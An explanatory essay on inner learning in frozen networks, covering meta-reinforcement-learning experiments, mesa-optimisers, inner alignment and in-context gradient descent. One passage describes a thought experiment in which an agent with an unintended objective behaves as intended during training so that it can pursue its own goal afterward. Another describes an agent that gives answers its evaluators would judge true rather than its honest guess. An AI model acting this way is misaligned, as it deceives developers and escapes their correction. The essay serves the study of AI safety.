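# Why a training loss exerts no direct pressure on a frozen model's inference-time learning

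## How a model with fixed weights can still learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, developers run the network on many examples, score its output, and change the weights to improve the score. The weights usually stop changing when training ends, but some networks still get better at a task while they work on it. For example, a language model that has three worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle in its prompt will often do better on the fourth, even though its weights haven't changed.

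This kind of improvement raises a question for AI safety. The training loss no longer changes the network, so what, if anything, keeps the later learning aimed at what the developers wanted? One argument holds that the training loss exerts no direct pressure on that learning. Judging this argument requires knowing what a training loss does to a network and where a network can store what it learns once its weights are fixed.

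### Loss, weights and activations

The training loss is the number that training reduces by changing the weights. Take the smallest possible network, with one weight w, which multiplies its input x by w. Suppose w is 2, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network outputs 4, and if the loss is the squared error it comes to 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here −8, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the gradient by an amount that a chosen constant, the learning rate, controls. With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 2 to 2.4, the output from 4 to 4.8, and the loss from 4 to 1.44. Written for all the weights θ of a large network at once, with learning rate η and loss L, the step is

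θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Reinforcement learning has no right answer to compare the network's output with. The network, now called an agent, takes actions, its environment returns rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. Reward has the same role as loss, except that training raises reward and lowers loss. Both affect the network only through the weight update in the formula. If η is zero, one can still compute the loss, but the network doesn't change.

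Weights persist from one run of the network to the next. Activations do not: they are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its current input. A recurrent network keeps some of its activations, the hidden state, and feeds them back to itself at the following step. If h is the hidden state and x the input, then at step t

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t); θ).

The function f and the weights θ stay the same at every step, while h depends on everything that has happened since the run began. In a language model, the context (the text so far) plays a similar role. The formula allows h to hold useful knowledge about the task.

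### A worked example

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two arms. The left arm pays one coin with probability p and the right arm with probability 1 − p. p varies from machine to machine, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the player never sees it. A developer trains a recurrent agent on thousands of these machines, with a hundred pulls on each. At every pull, the agent receives as input which arm it pulled last and whether that arm paid. Its hidden state starts blank at each new machine, and gradient steps adjust its weights to increase the number of coins it collects.

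A simple rule solves this problem as well as any rule can. It uses a counter that starts at zero. After each pull, the counter goes up by one if the left arm gave a reward or the right arm failed to, and down by one otherwise. The next pull is left if the counter is positive, right if it is negative, and either arm if it is zero. Training might well produce a model that does the equivalent, with the rule stored in its weights and the counter's current value in its hidden state.

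The developer now freezes the weights and gives the agent a new machine whose two arms pay one coin with probability 0.8 and 0.2. The agent starts with no information about which arm is better, so over many such machines it averages 0.5 coins on the first pull. Whichever arm it chose, the result moves the counter towards the better arm with probability 0.8. On the second pull it therefore picks the better arm four times in five and averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 coins. The average rises to 0.74 on the fourth pull, 0.77 on the sixth and 0.79 on the tenth, and continues to approach 0.8. If the hidden state is wiped, the average on the next pull returns to 0.5, because everything the agent had learned about this machine was stored in the counter.

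During training, the coins affect the agent in two ways. They are used in the gradient step, which changes the weights, and they are part of the agent's input, which changes its hidden state. Once the weights are frozen, the gradient step no longer changes them, but the coins in the input still change the hidden state.

### The meta-reinforcement-learning experiments

Training an agent over many tasks so that it learns each new task within a run is called meta-reinforcement learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to work by Hochreiter and others in 2001, in which a recurrent network received the correct answer to its previous question as an extra input and kept improving at new tasks with its weights held constant. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the agent's last action and the resulting reward.

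Their first experiment is close to the example above, except that the two payout probabilities were independent, so a result on one arm gave no information about the other and the agent had to explore. The network had only 48 recurrent units and received the last reward, the last action and the trial number as input. It trained on 20,000 machines for 100 pulls each. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and ran it on 300 new machines. They measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses by pulling the worse arm. The frozen network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems. The plots average the best five of 100 randomly drawn training settings, so these results are for well-tuned agents.

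In a control for that experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else, so reward still drove the gradient steps during training. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task. The agent had therefore been learning within a run from the reward it observed, and the reward used in the training procedure could not replace that input.

A harder bandit task, with eleven arms, shows that the procedure inside the network can do more than repeat whatever was just rewarded. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the best arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward encoded the position of the best arm. An agent maximizing only its next reward should ignore the eleventh arm, which gives 0.55 on average against 1.4 for a random pick among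 the others. The trained agent pulled it once, at the start, and then went straight to the best arm. UCB and Thompson sampling could not exploit the clue. Nobody had written an exploration rule into the network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an objective that counts reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore early.

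The procedure also reflects the structure of the machines used in training. Agents trained on machines with linked arms, where one arm's probability is 1 minus the other's, did well on new linked machines and worse on independent ones. The counter shows how this can happen. If the arms succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, both mostly fail, and because each failure counts as evidence for the other arm, the agent keeps switching between them.

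At about the same time, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built a similar agent at Berkeley and OpenAI, which they described in *RL²*. The title refers to using one reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn another, faster one. Their network received the current state of the environment, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag that marked the end of an episode. Its hidden state carried over between episodes of the same task and was reset when the task changed. Training aimed to maximize the total reward over all the episodes of a task. On bandit problems with independent arms, the network collected the following total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

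| Set-up | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The gap in the last row arose because reinforcement learning on the weights failed to find a better learning procedure that the network could represent. We know the network could represent one because, when Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method directly, it matched that method.

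The agent also had to find targets in mazes, which it saw only as images from inside. The layout and target stayed the same for two episodes, so an agent that remembered its first visit could take a shorter route on its second. On small mazes unseen in training, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. On mazes larger than any in training, it fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes but only 71.4% of large ones, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Performance roughly held in later episodes but did not improve.

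Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), with colleagues at DeepMind, applied the same kind of agent to neuroscience. They proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex the way an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the recurrent network, and that the prefrontal cortex then learns through changes in its activity. The argument here does not depend on whether they are right about the brain. Their article contains the closest published case to the 0.8 and 0.2 machine, in which a frozen network chooses between arms with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, tries both, and gradually settles on the better one. They reason that because the weights are fixed, the algorithm that set them cannot be producing this learning.

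Two other simulations in the article show this separation more clearly. In one, the reward probabilities were steady for a while and then began to shift. The frozen network relied more on recent results in the unstable periods, as people do in the same task, and its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used for its weight updates during training. The other simulation copied an experiment in which researchers had blocked or triggered dopamine signals in animals. The network now received a reward prediction error (the difference between the reward received and the reward expected) as input instead of the reward. Artificially lowering or raising this signal after the agent used one lever lowered or raised its preference for that lever, even where the signal no longer matched the lever's actual reward and with no change in any weight.

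### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in an online discussion of the 2018 article that readers were making far too much of such results, which he said follow from elementary theory. An agent that cannot see which arm is better has to choose based on what has happened so far, so any good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the problem must depend on the history of pulls and rewards. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that works will tend to find a good policy, and this one did. The policy it found conditions on observations, as all policies do. In his view, someone who knew this beforehand should not change their mind about anything after seeing the experiments.

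As a point about surprise this seems right, at least for the bandits, since the counter is a policy that conditions on its observations. But Shah did not deny that the agents learn. He wrote that one may reasonably describe the system both as conditioning on observations and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm, and he accepted that, as he understands the word, the learning happens in the activations. Both descriptions fit the same facts, which are that the weights stay fixed, behaviour changes with the history of the run, and reward rises as it changes. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the two. According to the paper, if training fully succeeds, it produces a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the best possible history-dependent policy and needs no further change to its parameters.

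### Inner learners and mesa-optimisers

Outer training is the process, usually gradient descent, that sets the weights over many training episodes. Inference time, or deployment, is when people run the trained model and no longer train it. The inner learner is the learning procedure that the trained weights carry out at inference time. In the slot-machine example, it is the rule for updating and using the counter. The inner objective is whatever the inner learner's changes during a run tend to improve. For the counter, this is the rate at which the "paid" signal arrives at its input. If the signal is inverted, so that it arrives when an arm fails to pay, the same frozen weights will settle on the arm that pays 0.2.

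The term "mesa-optimiser" is better known but narrower. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective function. Gradient descent fits the definition, since it searches through possible weights. When gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and they call the criterion it uses in its search the mesa-objective.

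The counter agent is an inner learner but not a mesa-optimiser, because it does not generate or score alternatives. It stores one number and chooses its action by that number's sign. It collects more and more coins, but no part of the network represents coins as something to maximise. Hubinger and colleagues stress this difference between effect and mechanism, using the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Another network might play the same machines by generating several possible sequences of pulls, estimating the payout of each and starting on the best. That network would meet their definition of a mesa-optimiser, but a person who watched only the pulls and the coins might be unable to tell it from the counter.

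The published experiments therefore leave the matter open. Wang and colleagues gave a frozen network a two-stage choice task that psychologists had designed to separate planning from habit, and its choices showed the pattern that usually indicates planning. The researchers warned that a simpler system with a suitable internal representation of the task can produce the same pattern, and they suspected that their network was such a system. The 2019 paper ranks the experiments by Duan's and Wang's teams as the closest that machine learning had then come to producing mesa-optimisers, but it does not call the agents mesa-optimisers. Evan Hubinger, its first author, later agreed with Shah that the 2018 results were not evidence about the networks' internal structure.

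That uncertainty matters little to the question of what a training loss can correct during use, because the counter changes its behaviour during a run while its weights stay fixed, and a planner would too.

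## The argument, premise by premise

### Two update rules

The argument compares two processes that take place in the same network. One changes its weights and the other changes its internal state. Written for many training episodes, the gradient step described earlier is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇J(θ(k)), where J(θ) is the average of the loss L over training episodes.

For the slot-machine agent, L is minus the number of coins collected in an episode of a hundred pulls, and the developer estimates its average from a sample of machines.

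At inference time, the rule is the one given earlier for a recurrent network:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t); θ*).

Here θ* stands for the weights at the end of training. Research on in-context reinforcement learning, in which a frozen model improves from a record of its own actions and rewards, uses the same rule. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the next context is the old context with the latest state, action and reward appended. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the restriction on the weights as θ(t+1) = θ(t) = θ. They contrast it with online reinforcement learning, where new experience may change θ.

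The inference rule contains no loss, gradient or learning rate. A reward can appear in it only as part of the input x.

The inference rule also applies during training. The slot-machine agent makes all hundred pulls with the same weights while its counter moves up and down, and the gradient step comes afterwards. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, describes the same schedule in *What is inner alignment?*, where the training signal arrives at the end of each outer episode (all the agent's attempts at one task). Some algorithms update more often, but on this schedule, freezing the weights removes the update after each run without changing anything within the run.

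### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The training loss changes a model's behaviour only by changing its weights.
2. After the developer freezes the weights, they do not change.
3. The model can still improve at something within a run.
4. What it improves at depends on what the model computes from its history.

Premise 1 follows from how gradient descent works, although there are two apparent exceptions. A developer may train ten networks and release the one with the lowest loss. The loss then affects behaviour without a gradient step, but it does so by determining which weights people will use. Someone may also type the current loss into a language model's prompt. That could change what the model writes, but the number is ordinary input text, and its effect depends on the weights the model already has. The premise concerns the loss as the quantity that training reduces.

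The second premise is true by definition of a frozen model. Whether a particular product meets it depends on its operators, who may continue to train it after release. *Learning without training* (2025) complicates the premise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to the paper, adding context to a transformer's input can have the same effect on its output as changing some of its weights. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 3. Without the context, it receives 2 from the previous layer and outputs 6. With the context, it receives 4 and outputs 12. A weight of 6 would also have produced 12 from the original input of 2, so adding the context has the same effect as doubling the weight.

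The stored weight is still 3, and if the user deletes the context, the output goes back to 6. The original result was for a simplified transformer block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to deeper blocks and more realistic ones, and checked it on small regression tasks. In these cases too, the training loss exerts no direct pressure on the apparent change of weights, because the context and the stored weights together determine that change.

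The bandit and maze experiments above support premise 3. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "in-context improvement" to mean the rise in performance as information about the task accumulates in the context. Run and Ding add that the context has to contain evidence the model can use to make better decisions later, so merely following a prompt does not qualify. The premise applies only to models that improve in this way.

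Premise 4 is easiest to see when the model receives no reward at all. Leike describes a version of meta-reinforcement learning in which rewards exist only during training and the agent never observes them. Suppose each pull of a slot machine now turns on a coloured light instead of paying a coin. The developer's training program scores a green light as 1 and any other colour as 0, but the agent sees only the lights. To score well across many machines, it has to treat green as if it were good. Leike calls what the agent has learned an implicitly represented reward function. After the developer freezes the weights and stops calculating scores, the agent can still find the arm that gives the most green light. It improves at this because of how its weights process colours.

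This also holds when the agent can see a reward, because the reward is part of its history and the weights still determine how the agent responds to it.

### What follows

The premises support the conclusion (conclusion A) that if the inner objective departs from the training objective, the training loss does not correct it during deployment. This follows from just two of the premises, that the loss can make a correction only by changing the weights and that the weights no longer change. The other two explain why the lack of correction matters, since the model continues to learn during a run and may get better at the wrong thing. If the green-light agent's weights treat turquoise as better than green, the frozen agent will get better at finding turquoise on any machine that offers it.

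Conclusion A concerns only the training loss. A user who notices the problem can still switch the agent off, and an engineer can still retrain it. The conclusion is also conditional, so it does not show how often inner objectives depart from training objectives.

People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, conclusion B, that nothing in gradient descent constrains the inner objective. This doesn't follow. The inference rule contains the trained weights θ*, and θ* is itself a product of the loss. If T stands for the whole training process, then θ* = T(L, training episodes, starting weights, learning rate). Putting this into the inference rule gives

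h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t); T(L, …)).

The loss is part of the rule after all, because it helped to determine the weights that the rule uses.

The four premises do not entail B, because all four are true of the slot-machine agent with the counter, and B is false of it. Training that agent to collect coins produced a rule that tends to find the better arm on every machine of the kind used in training, including machines the agent has never played.

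Reaching B requires the further premise that past training leaves no lasting constraint on what the frozen model will improve at. This is a large claim about what training does to a network, and the end of training does not support it. Those who reject it argue that training has already fixed the model's dispositions, or that trained behaviour generalises to new conditions.

Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that once training is finished, a learned algorithm's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their name for the training objective. This is not conclusion B, because they immediately add that, to the extent that training selected the algorithm on the basis of that objective, its output will score well on it. They expect problems when conditions change, because a mesa-optimiser computes its actions from its own objective and will tend to keep pursuing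 it.

### Replacing the loss

One can test the two conclusions by imagining that the developer reverses the training objective, so that the program now scores an agent on how few coins it collects.

Suppose first that she does this after freezing the weights, which is the case conclusion A covers. The program computes a different number, but nothing uses it to change the agent. On a machine whose arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the agent makes the same choices as before and still averages 0.79 coins on its tenth pull.

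Suppose she makes the change before training begins. If training succeeds again, it will probably produce an agent with the equivalent of the same counter but the choice reversed, pulling the right arm when the counter is positive and the left when it is negative. On the same machine, this agent averages 0.5 coins on the first pull, 0.32 on the second and 0.21 on the tenth. It too has frozen weights and learns within a run, but it learns to avoid coins. The difference between the agents comes entirely from the loss used in training, so that loss must have a lasting effect on what the inner learner improves at.

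Training with a different loss does not always produce a different agent. If the developer doubles the loss and halves the learning rate, every gradient step stays the same, and she gets the same agent. So replacing the loss before training may or may not change the agent, but replacing it after the model is frozen never does.

She can also invert the agent's "paid" signal, as in the earlier case, without changing the loss or the weights. The table compares these changes.

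| What the developer reverses | Frozen weights | Average coins on the tenth pull |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 0.79 |
| The training objective, after freezing | Original | 0.79 |
| The training objective, before training | Different | 0.21 |
| The "paid" signal in the agent's input | Original | 0.21 |

The last two agents get equally few coins, but for different reasons. Training has given one a rule for avoiding coins. The other still has the original rule, and would again find the better arm on its next machine if someone repaired the signal.

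### Three meanings of "pressure"

All of these changes involve what one might loosely call reward pressure on the agent. "Pressure" can mean correction by the training loss, the lasting result of earlier selection, or a reward that the agent observes. Much of the confusion between A and B comes from using one word for all three.

Here, a training loss exerts direct pressure on behaviour when an update computed from that loss corrects the behaviour while it occurs. If, during training, the slot-machine agent develops a habit of staying too long on a bad arm, it will collect fewer coins, and later gradient steps will tend to weaken the habit. This pressure ends when the developer freezes the weights. The claim that the loss exerts no direct pressure on a frozen model restates conclusion A.

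Past selection produced the agent's present weights. It no longer changes the agent, but its effects last as long as the weights do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that one should not assume the agent will take reward itself as its goal. Suppose an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the object and for reaching red things.

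Turner limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices from rewards without building a model of its environment. According to a later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two disagree about what past selection tends to produce. Neither position implies that selection continues after the weights are frozen, so conclusion A does not depend on who is right. Both positions are inconsistent with B, because on either view training shapes what the agent pursues.

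A reward that the agent observes as input is information that can change its behaviour a great deal. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a simple way to give such information to a frozen language model. After each attempt at a task, a program uses a fixed template to add the text of the attempt and its reward to the prompt. The model's next attempt depends on this growing record, so its behaviour can change between attempts without any gradient step.

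Observing a reward does not by itself make a model seek more of it. The coin-seeking agent and the coin-avoiding agent receive the same "paid" signal, but their weights lead them to respond in opposite ways. Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways a model can get information about the training objective. Weight updates may build that information into the model's own objective. If the information comes through the model's inputs, the model may instead represent the training objective as a fact about its surroundings while pursuing something else.

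Even an agent that seeks reward can fail to respond properly to the rewards it observes. Run and Ding discuss environments that change during an episode, where old evidence in the context can become misleading. If the slot machine swaps its two arms after fifty pulls, the counter will already have moved about thirty steps towards the arm that used to be better. After the swap, it drifts back by an average of 0.6 steps per pull, so it needs about fifty more pulls to return to zero. For most of the second half of the episode, the agent stays on the worse arm and averages about 0.2 coins, though it observes the result of every pull. If the developer had trained it on machines that swap arms, the low scores would have led to gradient steps towards a rule that forgets old results sooner, but observing the same low rewards does not change the rule that a frozen agent uses.

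### Outputs and objectives

B is false of the slot-machine agent, but a more modest claim, between A and B, is that training may constrain the inner objective without determining exactly what it is. The argument for this claim depends on what a loss measures, and it applies during training.

A loss is a function of what a model does in training episodes. Hubinger and colleagues express this with a pair of equations for the case where the trained model is a mesa-optimiser that always finds the best policy for its own objective:

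θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

"Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value, and E means the average. In the first equation, training chooses the weights θ whose policy π_θ does best on the training objective, O_base. In the second, a model with weights θ adopts the policy that does best on its own inner objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first equation, so it affects the result of training only through the policy it produces. Two inner objectives that lead to the same policy in every training episode therefore get the same score.

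In their example, pressing a button during training always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The agent gets a reward when the lamp is lit. An agent that aims to press the button as often as possible behaves exactly like one that aims to light the lamp, so both have the same loss. A person studying the training data could work out that the reward depends on the lamp, because it arrives only after the delay. The loss doesn't use that information, because it compares only outputs. If someone later disconnects the button from the lamp, the two agents may behave differently for the first time.

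An agent with an unintended objective can also behave as intended during training so that it can pursue its own objective afterward. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent on a grid of nine squares that is rewarded for reaching corner A, but whose own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the developer updates the weights only after each of the first two. The example assumes that the agent's internal model includes all these facts. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, an update will make it go to A from then on, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, exactly as an agent with the intended objective would, no update changes its objective, and it can reach B in the remaining three. This thought experiment makes strong assumptions and does not show that training would produce such an agent,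 but it does show that a perfect training score would not rule one out.

Developers can add a term to the loss that depends on the network's internals, commonly weight regularisation, which penalises large weights. Two networks with identical outputs can then get different scores. Hubinger and colleagues describe this sort of selection as usually very coarse. The penalty favours whichever network has smaller weights, and that could be the button-presser.

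Training can also be more likely to produce one network than the other even when their losses are equal, because the starting weights, the architecture and the path of gradient descent all affect the outcome. These influences also constrain the inner objective, which is another reason to reject B, but they don't necessarily favour the objective that the developers intended.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) present a formal result about the same gap in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an AI trained to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers against those measurements. They also want to ask whether the sun was shining, but they did not measure that, so the feedback cannot depend directly on the sunshine. One agent might always report its own best guess, while another might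 give whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Both do equally well in training if the evaluations are correct throughout, but their answers can differ when the evaluators are mistaken.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem applies to strategies that do not favour one agent over another when both act optimally under every change in the environment, so it would not cover a method that somehow favoured the honest one. It also does not rule out a strategy that produces an honest agent nearly every time. The theorem supports the claim that behaviour in training does not settle the objective, but it is far from establishing B.

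## What the learner inside a frozen model optimises

Good behaviour in training does not fully determine the inner objective. The argument also assumes that a frozen learner has an inner objective. This is easy to check for the slot-machine agent, whose counter rule can be written in a few lines, but nobody has such a summary for a large network.

The objective of a learner inside a frozen model can be stored only in the model's weights or in the information that reaches the model during a run. An objective in the weights stays as it was when training ended, while one that arrives with the input can change from run to run and may come from someone other than the developer.

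### An objective built into the update rule

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out by hand a set of weights with which a single layer of a transformer learns from its context. Suppose the context holds two pairs of numbers, (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the input 4 with no answer. The pairs fit the rule y = 3x, so the right answer is 12. An ordinary program could find the rule by starting with a weight w of 0 and taking gradient steps on the squared error over the N pairs in the context:

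L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x − y)².

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves w from 0 to 1.5, so the program outputs 6. The second step moves w to 2.25, and the output becomes 9.

A frozen layer cannot change w, but it can get the same result by changing the data. After the first step, the rule y = 1.5x accounts for 1.5 of the first target and 3 of the second. Keeping w at 0 and lowering the targets from 3 and 6 to 1.5 and 3 leaves the same errors.

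Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, can make this change. Each pair here is one token, the unit of input. The layer computes a key, a query and a value from every token. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each context token, uses the products to weight the corresponding values, and adds up the results. Standard attention also passes the products through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The construction omits this step, which makes the attention "linear". Its weights do the following.

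1. The key and the query copy a token's input x and ignore its target y.
2. The value is the current error, w₀x − y, where w₀ is the starting weight. With w₀ = 0, this is −y.
3. A last matrix multiplies the sum by the learning rate divided by N, and the layer adds the result to the token's y entry.

The unanswered token has x = 4, and its y entry starts at 0. The sum is (−3)(1 × 4) + (−6)(2 × 4) = −60, and multiplying by 0.2/2 gives −6. The network reverses the sign and outputs 6, as the program did. The same operation lowers the two targets to 1.5 and 3, so a second identical layer performs the second gradient step.

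| Gradient steps, or layers | w in the program | Targets left in the transformer | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 and 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 0.375 and 0.75 | 10.5 |

In this case the weights set the objective, which is to reduce squared error. They also determine which part of a token the learner treats as the target, where it starts and how large a step it takes. The context supplies only the pairs. If a user replaces them with (1, −3) and (2, −6), the layer moves towards y = −3x, but no choice of pairs will make it minimise a different kind of error.

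The layer calculates the change that a gradient step on L would make, but never L itself, so a researcher who searched the activations for the value of the loss would not find it. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimisers, but it is at least doubtful that the networks meet the stricter definition of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

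To test whether training would produce these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression tasks. Each task had a new random linear rule and ten example pairs, and each input was ten numbers between −1 and 1. The training loss was the squared error on the unanswered token, averaged over many tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer did as well as one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its predictions depended on the input in almost exactly the same way. They also corrected the trained weights for scale and averaged them with the hand-made ones. The averaged layer performed just as well, which is better evidence of a shared method than matching scores alone.

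The errors of the trained layer and the gradient step also rose together when the researchers drew inputs from a wider range than in training. The small example shows why. If the pairs are (3, 9) and (6, 18), the rule is still y = 3x, but a step with learning rate 0.2 now takes w from 0 to 13.5, well past the correct value of 3. The learner has the right objective, but its step size suits other data. The training loss would have penalised this overshoot during training, but it can't change a frozen layer. Conclusion A therefore covers failures of competence as well as departures from the intended objective.

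### An objective that arrives as a reward

The meta-reinforcement-learning agents described earlier get part of their objective from outside. The slot-machine agent's weights make it seek the "paid" signal, but the machine's operator decides what triggers it. If the operator connects the signal to a tray of raffle tickets instead of coins, the agent will collect tickets with the same frozen weights.

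The weights still contribute more than a general tendency to seek reward. The reward input is one number per step, and it doesn't specify how much reward to give up now for more later. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm task, the agent gave up some reward on its first pull to find the best arm. Training had made it act as though total reward over the episode mattered, so that part of the objective was in the weights.

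This lets the operator influence a frozen learner to some extent, which the training loss can no longer do. But that influence depends on the agent's weights still making it act to increase the signal, and on the signal still tracking what the operator wants.

### An objective that the learner must reconstruct

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike calls the set-up behind the machine with coloured lights "rewardless" meta-reinforcement learning. In his general version, each pull of an arm shows the agent a list of numbers, o, and the hidden reward is r = f(o) for some fixed function f. The agent has to learn an approximation of f, and once training ends, only the approximation is still used.

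Leike defines an agent in this case as inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents does not match the desired one on the task it faces at test time. The same frozen weights can therefore be aligned on one set of machines and misaligned on another. For example, an agent whose implicit reward function wrongly ranks turquoise light above green counts as aligned as long as no machine offers turquoise.

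Leike's example of failure works the same way. The test machines follow the same rules as the training machines but produce observations from a different distribution. A neural network that approximates f well in one region may approximate it badly in another. The agent then efficiently learns which arm scores best on its inaccurate version of f. Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks, which means unfreezing the weights.

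The definition assumes that researchers can tell which reward function a network represents. Leike partly acknowledges this weakness, since he expects the representation to be hard to find or inspect. If a network stores its estimate of f separately from the procedure that uses it, researchers might locate the estimate and compare it with f. If the two are mixed together, researchers can rely only on the agent's choices, which may fit several functions, as in the button and lamp example.

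Of the cases so far, a frozen learner that receives no reward has the least information for correcting its mistakes. A regression learner sees right answers in its context, and a slot-machine agent sees the coins it wins. The rewardless agent sees nothing that depends on f except through o, which it may be misreading.

### An objective stated in the prompt

People usually tell a language model what they want in words or by example. Leike treats a prompt with worked examples as a small reinforcement-learning problem with a few episodes already played. To do well, the model has to work out the task's goal and then pursue it. The model sees no reward when it answers a user, so developers who use reinforcement learning to make it better at following such prompts have created a rewardless set-up, perhaps without noticing.

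The prompt may not determine the goal. For example, a prompt might pair 0 with 0 and 2 with 4, then leave the model to give the partner of 3. Doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9. Both rules fit the examples, so the model's preference for either answer comes from its weights.

A full description in words leaves less room for this, but the model still has to interpret it. Leike imagines a language model trained to play new board games from their written rules. Its users then invent a game and describe it in an unfamiliar way, for instance in another language. The model may misunderstand what counts as winning and plan very well towards the wrong result. The model may also help cause the situations in which it makes this mistake. In another of Leike's examples, its toxic language drives away some users, and those who stay prefer games whose winning conditions it misreads.

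An objective in a prompt has a practical advantage over one encoded in the weights, because anyone can read and edit it. But the model pursues its own interpretation of the words. Editing them may correct a misunderstanding, but it doesn't change the process that caused it, and the model will use that same process to interpret the next prompt.

### What training installs

In their first experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to solve regression problems from examples, so learning from context was the whole task. By contrast, developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token in a sequence, and its ability to learn from context appears as a by-product.

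Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. In the simplest version, each item was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a model had to estimate the current matrix from the items it had already seen.

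The trained models did this in two stages. Early layers joined each item to the one before it, which produced pairs of inputs and targets like those in the hand-made construction. Later layers behaved as if they were fitting a linear rule to these pairs by minimising squared error. A single linear layer again matched one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence for standard transformers with softmax is more indirect. The researchers could read the next item more accurately from the activations of each successive layer. As context length increased, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models also fell in nearly the same way as those of an improved form of gradient descent run for three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they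 had fitted the algorithm to the transformers' errors.

One of their later tests comes close to a real case of a frozen learner with the wrong inner objective. Without changing the trained models' weights, the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems as sequences of alternating inputs and answers. The models improved as they saw more examples, though nobody had trained them on such problems. But their early layers still joined every neighbouring pair of items, linking each input to its own answer and each answer to the unrelated input that followed. With n examples, the inner loss therefore contained n useful terms and n − 1 useless ones.

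As a result, the models settled on a worse solution than the examples allowed, and their error rose briefly at the start before it fell. Joining all neighbours had been right for every sequence in training but was wrong here, and the frozen models kept doing it however many examples they saw. The researchers improved the results considerably by training one special token and placing it between examples. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the improvement still came from a new round of training on the regression loss, applied to part of the input.

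Whether training produces such a learner depends on the data. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed one linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences. They proved that the trained layer performs exactly one gradient step on the least-squares problem if the first item of each sequence meets certain symmetry conditions. An item whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero meets these conditions.

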